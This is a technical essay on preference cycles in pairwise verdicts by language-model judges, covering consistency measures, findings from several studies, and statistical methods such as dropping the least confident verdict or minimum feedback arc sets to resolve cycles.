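Suppose a judge compares five summaries. Nine of its ten verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, but it prefers E to A. The summaries have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so there are $T = 10 - (3+3+1+0+0) = 3$ circular triples: A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. With five items $T_{\max}$ is 5, so $\zeta = 1 - 3/5 = 0.4$.

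One odd verdict, about the best and worst items, has produced three cycles. If the judge had instead reversed the neighbours D and E, all ten verdicts would fit the ranking A, B, C, E, D, and there would be no cycle. The number of cycles is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because it also depends on how far apart the misjudged items are in the ranking.

The three verdicts on a triple have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a judge that chooses at random makes a quarter of triples circular on average. The share of triples that are circular, $r = T/\binom{n}{3}$, is easier to compare between lists than $\zeta$, which also depends on the length of the list. If 5% of triples are circular, $\zeta$ is 0.90 for five items and 0.82 for thirty, and it approaches $1-4r$, or 0.80, for very long lists.

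*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, the cycle incidence rate, which is the share of item sets that contain at least one cycle of any length. The rate tends to rise with the size of the set, because a bigger set has more chances to contain a cycle, so the paper always uses sets of four. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the six pairs in a set would have a rate of 62.5%, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes fit a ranking.

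### Rates and their conditions

Liu and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with several candidate answers per question. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used long answers to open-ended questions, asked about each pair three times and took the majority verdict. Xu and colleagues compared three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the token probabilities.

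| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Sets of four answers | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sets of four answers | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triples, with some left out | 4.7% | 33% or more |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Triples, with some left out | 12.2% | 33% or more |
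| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Triples, with some left out | 15.3% | 33% or more |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | All triples | 4.0% to 8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | All triples | 20.9% to 22.9% | 25% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that GPT-4o is more consistent than DeepSeek-V3.2. When there are no ties, a set of four items with a cycle contains one or two circular triples out of four. DeepSeek's 8.2% of sets therefore corresponds to between 2% and 4% of triples, which is below GPT-4o's 4.7%. (The conversion is rough, because about 8% of the verdicts in the study by Liu and colleagues were ties.)

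Jahan and colleagues use yet another denominator for their rates. They leave out triples in which B beats both A and C, since no verdict on A and C could then complete a cycle. This removes two of the eight possible outcomes, neither of them circular, and raises the rate for a judge that flips coins from a quarter to a third. If they also leave out triples in which B loses to both, that rate is a half.

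The rate of cycles depends on the items being compared, even when the judge and the method stay the same. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. Xu and colleagues then found the most cycles among triples drawn from 20 chatbots where the differences in quality were smallest. A benchmark full of close comparisons will make any good judge look less consistent than a benchmark of easy ones.

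GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no such pattern, and its rate of preference cycles is close to that of coin flips. On more than 96% of instructions, it reversed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging two opposite verdicts tends to give a preference near 0.5, so small chance differences decide which side of 0.5 it falls on.

Cycle rates are safer to compare within one study than across studies. In the study by Jahan and colleagues, all three judges agreed with human preferences on 68% to 69% of pairs, yet Gemini's cycle rate was three times GPT-4o's. A judge's accuracy on single pairs therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether its verdicts are consistent with each other.

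### Near misses

A count of cycles treats a slight inconsistency like a flat contradiction. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a preference of 0.49 for A over C makes a cycle, and so does a preference of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore add a measure of soft non-transitivity, based on the rule that log-odds should add up along a chain. Writing $s_{AC}$ for the log-odds of preferring A to C, and $s_{BC}$ for B to C, they predict the preference for A over B:

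$$\hat{P}(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}$$

They make the same prediction for the other two pairs and average the gaps between predicted and observed preferences. They measure each gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the distributions become more different.

GPT-4-Turbo's average on the soft measure was 0.112 when the chatbots differed clearly and 0.143 when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 throughout. GPT-4-Turbo had the same cycle rate, 3.98%, on two groups of chatbots, but its soft-measure averages for them were 0.112 and about 0.122.

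Most of these contradictions disappear when researchers average over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the overall win rates of the 20 chatbots, but they did find a milder inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their contests against each other, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If the win rates were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have scored 0.68 against Claude, but it scored 0.72.

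### Few cycles and stable rankings

A judge that produces few cycles can still rank the items differently on every run. Pokharel and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that shuffles the items at random and then answers every pair according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its rankings are worthless because they are random. Conversely, if a method returns the same circular verdicts on every run, any fixed rule for turning them into a ranking will give the same result each time.

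To see whether real models show this split, the researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models compared homeless households from St. Louis, listed separately as single adults, families and young people, and also compared patients from an emergency department. Each list had 325 to 698 cases, and asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so they sampled 40% of the pairs. The chance that all three pairs in a triple were sampled is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, which still gives about 360,000 complete triples for the shortest list.

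Two rankings were made for each list, each from an independent sample of pairs, and compared for agreement. Llama 3 8B had the best coefficient of consistency on all four lists, but its two rankings never agreed the most, and on two lists they agreed the least. Qwen 2.5 7B's rankings agreed the most on all four lists, although its coefficient of consistency was the worst on three.

A simulation explains part of the difference. With 30 items and a fixed level of noise, agreement between rankings rose from about 0.55 when 20% of pairs were sampled to 1 when all were, since both rankings then used the same verdicts. The estimated coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86. More comparisons make a ranking more stable by averaging out errors, but they don't make the judge less prone to cycles. In the experiment, however, all three models answered the same share of pairs, so the number of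 comparisons can't explain why Qwen's rankings were more stable than Llama's.

### Cycles as random error

The simplest account is that the judge has one ranking and sometimes slips. Suppose that ranking is A, B, C, and that each verdict goes against it with probability $e$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if that verdict is right and both of the others are wrong:

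$$r = (1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 5% makes about 5% of triples circular. The share peaks at 25%, when the error rate is 50%. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives the same ceiling for people who have a single ranking and choose with random error. The ceiling assumes that the best and worst items are at least as easy to tell apart as any other pair.

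Errors are usually more common on close pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model builds this in. Let $a$ be the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B and $b$ the log-odds that it prefers B to C, so that the log-odds for A over C are $a+b$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the chances of the two kinds of cycle are

$$\text{one mistake: } \sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)\,\sigma(-a-b), \qquad \text{two mistakes: } \sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)\,\sigma(a+b).$$

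Since $\sigma(x) = e^x\sigma(-x)$, the two probabilities are equal. For example, both are 0.064 when $a = b = 1$. So even if cycles are just mistakes, half of them contain two mistakes rather than one.

Liu and colleagues argue that when a judge applies a single criterion, cycles typically come from random fluctuations, and they build a repair method on this view. This is more an assumption of their noise model than something their cycle rates demonstrate. Every rate in the table is below the ceiling for random error, but a judge with quite different problems could also have a low rate.

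If cycles came from fluctuations between runs, repeating the questions would remove many of them, but the evidence suggests it often doesn't. In the experiments described earlier, several judges gave the same verdict every time when the wording and order stayed the same. When Jahan and colleagues took the majority verdict of three runs at the least random setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a cycle rate of 15.3%. For random error to explain the cycles of such judges, it would have to vary between pairs but stay the same each time a pair was repeated.

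Random error also can't account for all of a judge's disagreement with people. GPT-4o differed from the human preference on 31% of pairs in that study. If those differences had been independent random errors, about $0.31 \times 0.69$, or 21%, of triples would have been circular, but only 4.7% were. Much of the disagreement must come from steady differences in taste, noise in the human choices, or mistakes about neighbouring items in the ranking that create no cycle.

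Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triples in their real data stayed roughly constant as the number of items changed, whereas in a Bradley–Terry simulation with equally spaced items it falls with the square of the number of items. This difference is not further evidence against random error, because they made the shorter lists by drawing items at random from the full one. A random selection has the same expected share of circular triples as the full list, whatever produced the verdicts.

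### Cycles from several rankings

A model might switch between several rankings. Suppose that each time it answers, it picks one of three at random: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. A is above B in two of the three, so the model prefers A to B in two thirds of runs. It also prefers B to C and C to A in two thirds of runs, so its majority preferences form a cycle even though each answer follows a coherent ranking. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with rankings in place of voters.

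The rankings can also come from different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two language models is better. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, the majority votes of at least one set of three measures formed a cycle among three models. The search covered 20 combinations of measures per subject, so the figure doesn't show that cycles are typical. However, none of these cycles involves a mistake about any measure.

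Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. In a mixture of rankings, the shares of runs that support the three verdicts therefore add up to at most 200%. The ratings in the opening example, 90%, 80% and 60%, add up to 230%, so if they are shares of runs, no mixture of rankings could have produced them.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that mixtures of orderings explain language models' inconsistency better than noise does. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

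Their null model, the hypothesis they try to reject, is a single score for each item plus random noise with the same distribution for every item. This implies strong stochastic transitivity. If the model prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$ at least half the time, it should prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The researchers sorted the items by average win rate and measured the average shortfall over all triples in $S$, the set of triples in that order:

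$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in S}\max\bigl(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\bigr)$$

If a model prefers A to B in 70% of runs and B to C in 80%, the test requires it to prefer A to C in at least 80%. A model that does so in only 60% falls short by 20 percentage points, even though its majority preferences still rank A first, B second and C third, with no cycle. The test therefore detects many inconsistencies that are not cycles.

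Chawla and colleagues simulated data from a statistical model in which a bigger gap in average win rate always means a higher probability of winning, to find out how large a shortfall chance could produce. Nearly every combination of language model and task had a larger shortfall than chance could explain in the simulations, and the violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. Some violations were full cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

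Rejecting this null model doesn't rule out a single ranking, because the noise may differ between items. Suppose a judge gives A, B and C average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with very noisy scores for A (a standard deviation of 5) and almost no noise for the others. It prefers B to C nearly always, A to B about 58% of the time and A to C about 66%. This judge has a single ranking, but it fails the test badly because it prefers A to C much less often than B to C.

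The second part of the study fits a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. Each ranking $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ and a share $\alpha_k$ of coin-flip answers:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is item $i$'s score in ranking $k$. The effective number of rankings is 1 when one ranking has all the weight, and rises as the weight spreads across rankings.

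| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |

Gemma 4's results are hard to explain with the mixture account. The researchers report significant violations for every model and task, including the tasks where Gemma 4 has a single ranking. A single Bradley–Terry ranking can't produce such violations, so something else must have caused them in those tasks. The fitting method was less reliable in tests on artificial data with five rankings, so estimates near five deserve little weight.

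Predictive accuracy is a better argument for mixtures. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their verdicts from the rest. The mixture usually matched or beat a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, although five of the seven models had more than one ranking for jokes and four did for cities. The extra rankings on those tasks may be fitting noise.

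The rankings in a mixture can be wrong even when the mixture predicts well. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but in the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% put it third, and the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. A single ranking with great uncertainty about Denver would produce much the same pattern. Either way, the model is persistently wrong about Denver's size, so the error is not a random slip. Only on the jokes and moral dilemmas could the separate rankings reflect different but defensible standards.

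### Moral choices and the order of the question

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both accounts on moral judgements. They used previously published one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the worse of two violations for each of the 21 pairs of principles. Repeating this at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. The researchers measured each preference by token probability, with reasoning switched off, so the results contain no sampling noise.

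In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the favoured options fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin flips on 21 pairs would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. In 8 sets (13%), the model also gave at least 90% to the favoured option in every pair, and six of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 sets (22%) were compatible with a mixture of rankings. A mixture requires that, for any three principles,

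$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1.$$

If a model draws on a mixture of coherent rankings and always puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, every ranking in the mixture must put $x$ above $z$. A model that is undecided between $x$ and $z$ breaks this condition, even though its majority choices form a single ranking. The test is strict, because one small violation makes the whole set fail. Even so, failing it is evidence against the idea that these models usually draw on several coherent moral rankings.

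Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases (87%). In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven violations in one order and the second least serious in the other. Nothing morally relevant had changed, so at least one of those rankings misrepresents whatever standard Grok was applying.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's preferences over severity levels and orders, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For three of those four, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. Some of the mixture study's rankings may also reflect the prompt rather than the language model's values. Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each wording and order,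 but they acknowledge that their mixture model doesn't account for influences such as order.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) look for cycles by changing one feature of an option at a time. They took 100 outcomes from an earlier study that had found coherent values in language models, and made three better and three worse versions of each. For example, a human's ten minutes of happiness ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of their life. Models ranked two versions of the same outcome correctly 97.3% of the time.

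The models did worse when they compared each version with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. As the happiness improves, a coherent model should choose it over saving the alligator at least as often as before. According to the online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, the models' choices followed this pattern only 59.5% of the time on average. GLM-4.5 chose the happiness less often after two of the six improvements. Scores ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

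Not all of these failures are preference cycles. If a model chooses the happiness 90% of the time at one step and 80% at the next, it still prefers both versions to the alligator. Sampling noise can also make a coherent model appear to fail. The GLM-4.5 example used 20 trials per version, so a coherent model whose true chance of choosing the happiness rises from 40% to 50% would show a drop about one time in five.

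Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were less incoherent when given time to reason. But Xu and colleagues had found that asking GPT-4-Turbo for step-by-step reasoning increased the number of cycles, though it reduced the effect of position. The studies used different tasks and different generations of model, so it isn't clear that reasoning helps a model that is judging written answers.

### A cycle without a mistake

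Cycles can also arise when every verdict is correct. Take three dice, each with three numbers that are equally likely to come up:

- Die A: 2, 4, 9
- Die B: 1, 6, 8
- Die C: 3, 5, 7

Suppose a judge must say which of two dice is more likely to show the higher number. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, so any two dice can land in nine equally likely ways. A beats B in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat the 1 and its 9 beats all three numbers. B beats C in five, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5 and its 8 beats all three. C beats A in five, because its 3 beats the 2 and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

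If the judge is rating the chance that its chosen die wins a single roll, the calibrated rating is 56% for every pair. If it is rating its confidence that the chosen die is more likely to win, the rating should be 100% for every pair, because the answer can be calculated. In both cases the ratings are equal, and the judge has made no mistake that they could help identify.

Unequal ratings can be worse. Butler and Pogrebna describe three investment portfolios whose returns are independent:

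- Portfolio A returns \$4 million with probability 2/3 and \$1 million otherwise.
- Portfolio B returns \$3 million for certain.
- Portfolio C returns \$5 million with probability 1/3 and \$2 million otherwise.

If option A does better than B with probability 2/3, B does better than C with probability 2/3, and C does better than A with probability 5/9, a judge with calibrated confidence would rate these three verdicts 67%, 67% and 56%. The weakest-link rule would then discard the verdict that C is better than A because it has the lowest confidence, even though it is as correct as the other two.

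Whether a cycle appears depends on the question. All three portfolios return \$3 million on average, and all three dice average 5, so a judge asked about averages would call them equal. But people often compare language models by asking which one usually wins. Three chatbots whose answers vary in quality like the dice would form a cycle on a leaderboard of win rates, even with a perfect judge. Xu and colleagues found no such cycle among their 20 chatbots, so these cycles may seldom matter for leaderboards.

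People sometimes have cyclic preferences even when nobody tells them to pick the likelier winner. Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three lotteries on the same principle and asked people to choose between them in pairs. For one set, 59% of participants chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second, though random error around one ranking could produce at most 25%. For the other sets, between 4% and 35% of choices were cyclic.

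Calibration limits how confident a judge can be in a cycle like that of the dice. Butler and Pogrebna cite a proof by Steinhaus and Trybula that the smallest of the three winning probabilities can't exceed $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, or about 61.8%. If a judge reports 90%, 85% and 80% as the chances that each item in a cycle beats the next, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

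## The rule of dropping the least confident judgement

The weakest-link rule gives the likeliest ranking if four premises hold:

- The items have one true ranking.
- Before the judge gives any verdict, every ranking is equally likely.
- The judge's errors are independent, so a mistake on one pair makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely.
- Each verdict is right with a known probability above one half.

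Theorists of noisy comparisons make a similar starting assumption. The basic model in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) gives every vote the same probability of agreeing with the true ranking. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) let the probability vary between pairs, provided it exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount.

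### One cycle of three

Let $p_i$ be the probability that verdict $i$ is right. If a certain ranking is the true one, the chance of getting the observed verdicts is the product of $p_i$ for every verdict that fits it and $1-p_i$ for every verdict that it overrules. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L(\text{ranking}) = \sum_i \ln p_i \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{overruled}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

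The first sum is the same for every ranking, so the most likely ranking is the one whose overruled verdicts have the smallest total log-odds. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) uses the same total to combine pairwise probabilities into one list.

When $p_i$ is above one half, $w_i$ is positive, so each additional verdict that a ranking contradicts makes it less likely. Every ranking of three items whose verdicts form a cycle contradicts at least one verdict, and for each verdict there is a ranking that contradicts only that verdict. The most likely ranking therefore contradicts only the verdict with the lowest log-odds, which is also the one with the lowest rating.

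In the opening example, the model preferred A to B at 90%, B to C at 80% and C to A at 60%. Dividing each ranking's likelihood by the total of all six, 0.560, gives its probability:

| Ranking | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 | 0.51 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.19 |
| A, C, B | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 | 0.13 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0.09 |
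| B, A, C | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 0.06 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.02 |

The verdict for C over A is wrong in three of these rankings, with a combined probability of 0.70, so dropping it is probably correct. But the ranking that reverses this verdict alone has a probability of only 0.51, because another verdict is also wrong in the other two rankings, which have a combined probability of 0.19. A user who only wants the best summary can be more confident, since A comes first with probability 0.64.

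If the model had given all three verdicts at 80%, each would be wrong with probability 0.40. The three most likely rankings would tie at 0.27, leaving no basis for choosing which verdict to drop. A verdict at 80% is normally right four times in five, but being part of this cycle lowers that to three times in five.

The two examples also suggest reversing a verdict when it is more likely wrong than right, and otherwise just dropping it. Reversing C over A is an improvement on average because that verdict is probably wrong. When every verdict has 80% confidence, reversing any one of them is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Producing a ranking still requires overruling at least one verdict, but someone who only wants reliable pairs, for example as training data, can leave the doubtful ones out.

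In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues give some evidence for removing conflicting verdicts rather than reversing them. They trained a model on a judge's verdicts after resolving the cycles in different ways. The model scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark when they removed the verdicts that conflicted with an overall ranking, and 51.0 when they reversed them. The standard deviation over five runs was about one point in each case.

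### Miscalibrated ratings

A strictly increasing recalibration keeps the ratings in order, so it doesn't change which judgement the rule drops from a single cycle, provided that the recalibrated probabilities are still above one half. A badly overconfident judge's ratings can therefore still lead the rule to drop the right judgement. But if two of the three probabilities fell below one half, the most likely ranking would reverse both of those judgements.

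Recalibration does change how far to trust the result. Suppose that verdicts this judge rates at 90%, 80% and 60% are right 75%, 65% and 55% of the time. The rule still returns A, B, C, but the probability that the dropped verdict, C over A, is wrong falls from 0.70 to 0.59, and the probability that the whole ranking is right falls from 0.51 to 0.32. Someone who wants to send doubtful cycles to a human therefore needs calibrated numbers, though the rule works without them.

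### How often the lowest rating finds the mistake

What the rule does need is discrimination. Suppose that exactly one verdict in a cycle is wrong. Let ratings of wrong verdicts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ratings of right verdicts a normal distribution with mean $d$ and the same spread, all independent. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{wrong verdict is lowest}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\,\Phi(d-x)^2\,dx,$$

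where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For each rating $x$ of the wrong verdict, $\Phi(d-x)$ is the chance that a given right verdict has a higher one, and the square covers both right verdicts. Percentages can't really be normal, because they stop at 100. But the result depends only on the order of the ratings, so it also holds for any scale that stretches or squeezes these values without creating ties.

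| AUROC | Lowest rating is the wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 83% |

If the AUROCs on MMLU carried over to pairwise verdicts, which is doubtful, the lowest confidence rating would fall on the mistaken verdict about half the time for GPT-5.4 and about 70% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures are better than chance, but the rule would still drop a correct verdict in a third to a half of cycles, so it is an unreliable way to resolve them.

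Cycles with two mistakes lower the success rate further, because changing one verdict cannot restore the true ranking. At an AUROC of 0.7, the rule drops the only right verdict in 16% of such cycles, compared with 33% for a random choice. If every verdict has an 80% chance of being right, a fifth of cycles contain two mistakes. The rule would then restore the true ranking in about 45% of all cycles, compared with 27% for a random choice.

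AUROC alone doesn't determine the rule's success rate when ratings tie. Suppose a judge uses only two ratings, high and low, and the rule picks at random among verdicts tied for lowest. If the judge gives a low rating to 40% of its wrong verdicts and none of its right ones, its AUROC is 0.7, and the rule finds a single mistake among three verdicts 60% of the time. Another judge gives a low rating to all of its wrong verdicts but also to 60% of its right ones. Its AUROC is also 0.7, but the rule finds the mistake only 52% of the time.

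In practice, ties at the highest rating are a bigger problem. Gemma 3 4B gave its highest rating to 97.7% of its trivia answers. If a judge did the same with its verdicts, and rated each one independently, all three ratings would tie in about 93% of cycles, and the rule could only choose at random which verdict to drop.

Cycles are also more common among close calls. If the chance of error is $e$ on every pair, a share $e(1-e)$ of triples are circular, as shown earlier. Suppose half of the triples a judge sees are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 40% error rate. About 4.8% of the easy triples and 24% of the hard ones are circular, so hard triples supply 83% of the cycles. An AUROC over all verdicts partly measures how well confidence separates easy pairs from hard ones, which is of little use inside a cycle where all three pairs are hard. The table above should use the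 AUROC among verdicts in the same cycle, which is probably lower than published figures.

### What the other comparisons add

With more than three items, the pattern of verdicts can help locate a mistake even without confidence ratings. Suppose the true order of four items is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the judge gets every pair right except one, preferring 4 to 1. The triples (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 4) are then circular, and the only verdict they share is the one for 4 over 1.

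Reversing the verdict of 4 over 1 restores a consistent ranking, while every other ranking overrules at least two verdicts. If each of the six verdicts has an 80% chance of being right, 4 over 1 is wrong with probability 0.65, and each of the other five is wrong with probability at most 0.35. In a lone cycle of three at 80%, each verdict was wrong with probability 0.40, so the improvement comes entirely from asking about a fourth item.

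The judge's confidence in 4 over 1 can outweigh this evidence only if it is above about 94%. The alternatives to reversing that verdict overrule two others, each with odds of 4 to 1 (80%), so the odds for 4 over 1 would have to exceed 16 to 1. If the judge rated 4 over 1 at 90% and the rest at 80%, the most likely ranking would still overrule 4 over 1, even though it had the highest rating.

Liu and colleagues explain why this pattern is general. Suppose that each verdict is right with probability $p$ and that the judge wrongly prefers a low item to a high one, with several others ranked between them. Each item in between completes a cycle if the judge places it correctly against both, which happens with probability $p^2$. A right verdict can be part of a cycle only if the judge makes a mistake elsewhere, so the probability that a third item completes a cycle with it is at most $p(1-p)$.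 A mistake that spans nearly the whole ranking should therefore be in at least $p/(1-p)$ times as many cycles as a right verdict, or four times as many when $p$ is 0.8.

They also simulated sets of 8 to 12 items with 70% to 90% of verdicts right. Their method builds an overall order from each item's wins and losses and removes the verdicts that conflict with it. On average, 85.2% of the removed verdicts were wrong, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. The share of removed verdicts that were wrong rose from 76.3% with eight items to 91.6% with twelve. Another passage of the same appendix gives this share as 50% to 70% in practice, without explaining the difference. They warn that the method is weak with three items. This is unavoidable because all three verdicts then lie in the same cycle.

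Braverman and Mossel show that if a judge compares every pair once, with independent errors, the most likely order given all the answers is close to the true one with high probability. On average, items are out of place by an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the list, and the worst-placed item is off by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the length. Their setting doesn't allow asking about the same pair again, so it suits judges that return the same verdict on every run.

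Structure can't correct a mistaken verdict between two adjacent items, because swapping them changes only whether the ranking fits that verdict. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) identifies this as a weakness of methods that minimise the overruled verdicts, since they decide locally and ignore how the two items did against all the others. Under the four premises, once X and Y are adjacent, it makes no difference that X beat eight of ten other items and Y beat six, though that seems like evidence for X. The paper gives a case in which such methods fail to separate two quite different orders at least half the time.

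### Overlapping cycles

When cycles share verdicts, finding the most likely ranking means choosing which set of verdicts to overrule. Each verdict is an arc, or arrow, from winner to loser in a graph. A feedback arc set is a set of arcs whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum weighted feedback arc set is the one with the smallest total weight. If every pair has a verdict and the weights are log-odds, the most likely ranking overrules exactly the verdicts in this minimum set.

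If every verdict is equally reliable, the weights are equal, and the best ranking is simply the one that overrules the fewest verdicts. With unequal weights, it may overrule more. Liu, Chen and Yan give an example with four items and these log-odds:

| Verdict | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| C over A | 25 |
| A over B | 15 |
| A over D | 8 |
| D over C | 6 |
| B over C | 5 |
| B over D | 2 |

The ranking A, B, D, C overrules only one verdict, C over A, but with a penalty of 25. The ranking C, A, B, D overrules two verdicts, D over C and B over C, with a total penalty of 11, so it is far more likely. In related random examples, the ranking that overruled the fewest verdicts was not the most likely one in 14.7% of cases with four items and 63.6% of cases with 32.

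Stated percentages can't express log-odds as large as these. A rating of 99% has log-odds of only 4.6, while a rating of 100% has infinite log-odds, which no other evidence could overrule. If a judge rated every verdict in a cycle at 100%, all six rankings would have probability zero. Anyone using the formula has to cap the ratings below 100%, and for a judge that often writes "100", the choice of cap could decide the ranking.

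Calibration now matters, because the log-odds are added together. Return to the four items with verdicts that fit 1, 2, 3, 4 except for 4 over 1, and suppose that the judge gave these ratings:

| Verdicts | Stated | Log-odds | Recalibrated | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2, 1 over 3, 2 over 3 | 95% | 2.94 each | 85% | 1.73 each |
| 4 over 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 over 4, 3 over 4 | 70% | 0.85 each | 65% | 0.62 each |

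The two serious candidates are the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, which overrules the verdict that item 4 beats item 1, and the ranking 4, 1, 2, 3, which overrules the verdicts that items 2 and 3 beat item 4. On the stated ratings, the penalty is 2.20 for overruling the one verdict at 90% and 1.69 for overruling the two at 70%, so item 4 comes first. After recalibration, the penalties are 1.10 for the one verdict and 1.24 for the two, so item 4 comes last, even though the judge's verdicts and the order of its ratings are unchanged.

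In the recalibrated version, the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 has a probability of 0.24 and 4, 1, 2, 3 has 0.20. This margin is narrow, so it would be reasonable to report that the position of item 4 is unsettled. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* makes the general point that the selected ranking can change with the probabilities a user assumes.

That paper also notes, following Condorcet, that the top item of the likeliest ranking isn't always the item most likely to be best. If the judge in the example had rated 4 over 1 at 87%, with everything else unchanged, the likeliest ranking would still be 4, 1, 2, 3, with a probability of 0.37. But item 1 would be the best item with probability 0.51 and item 4 with probability 0.41, because item 1 comes first in more of the other plausible rankings. Anyone choosing a single winner should therefore add up the probabilities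 of the rankings that each item tops.

### Working through the ratings in order

Other methods use only the order of the ratings, so they don't depend on calibration. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (2026), a set of course notes for Harvard's CS 1360, discusses Condorcet's proposal for resolving multiple cycles by deleting the weakest preferences one by one until no cycle is left. In the notes' example, the preferences from strongest to weakest are c over d, a over d, b over c, a over c, d over b, and b over a.

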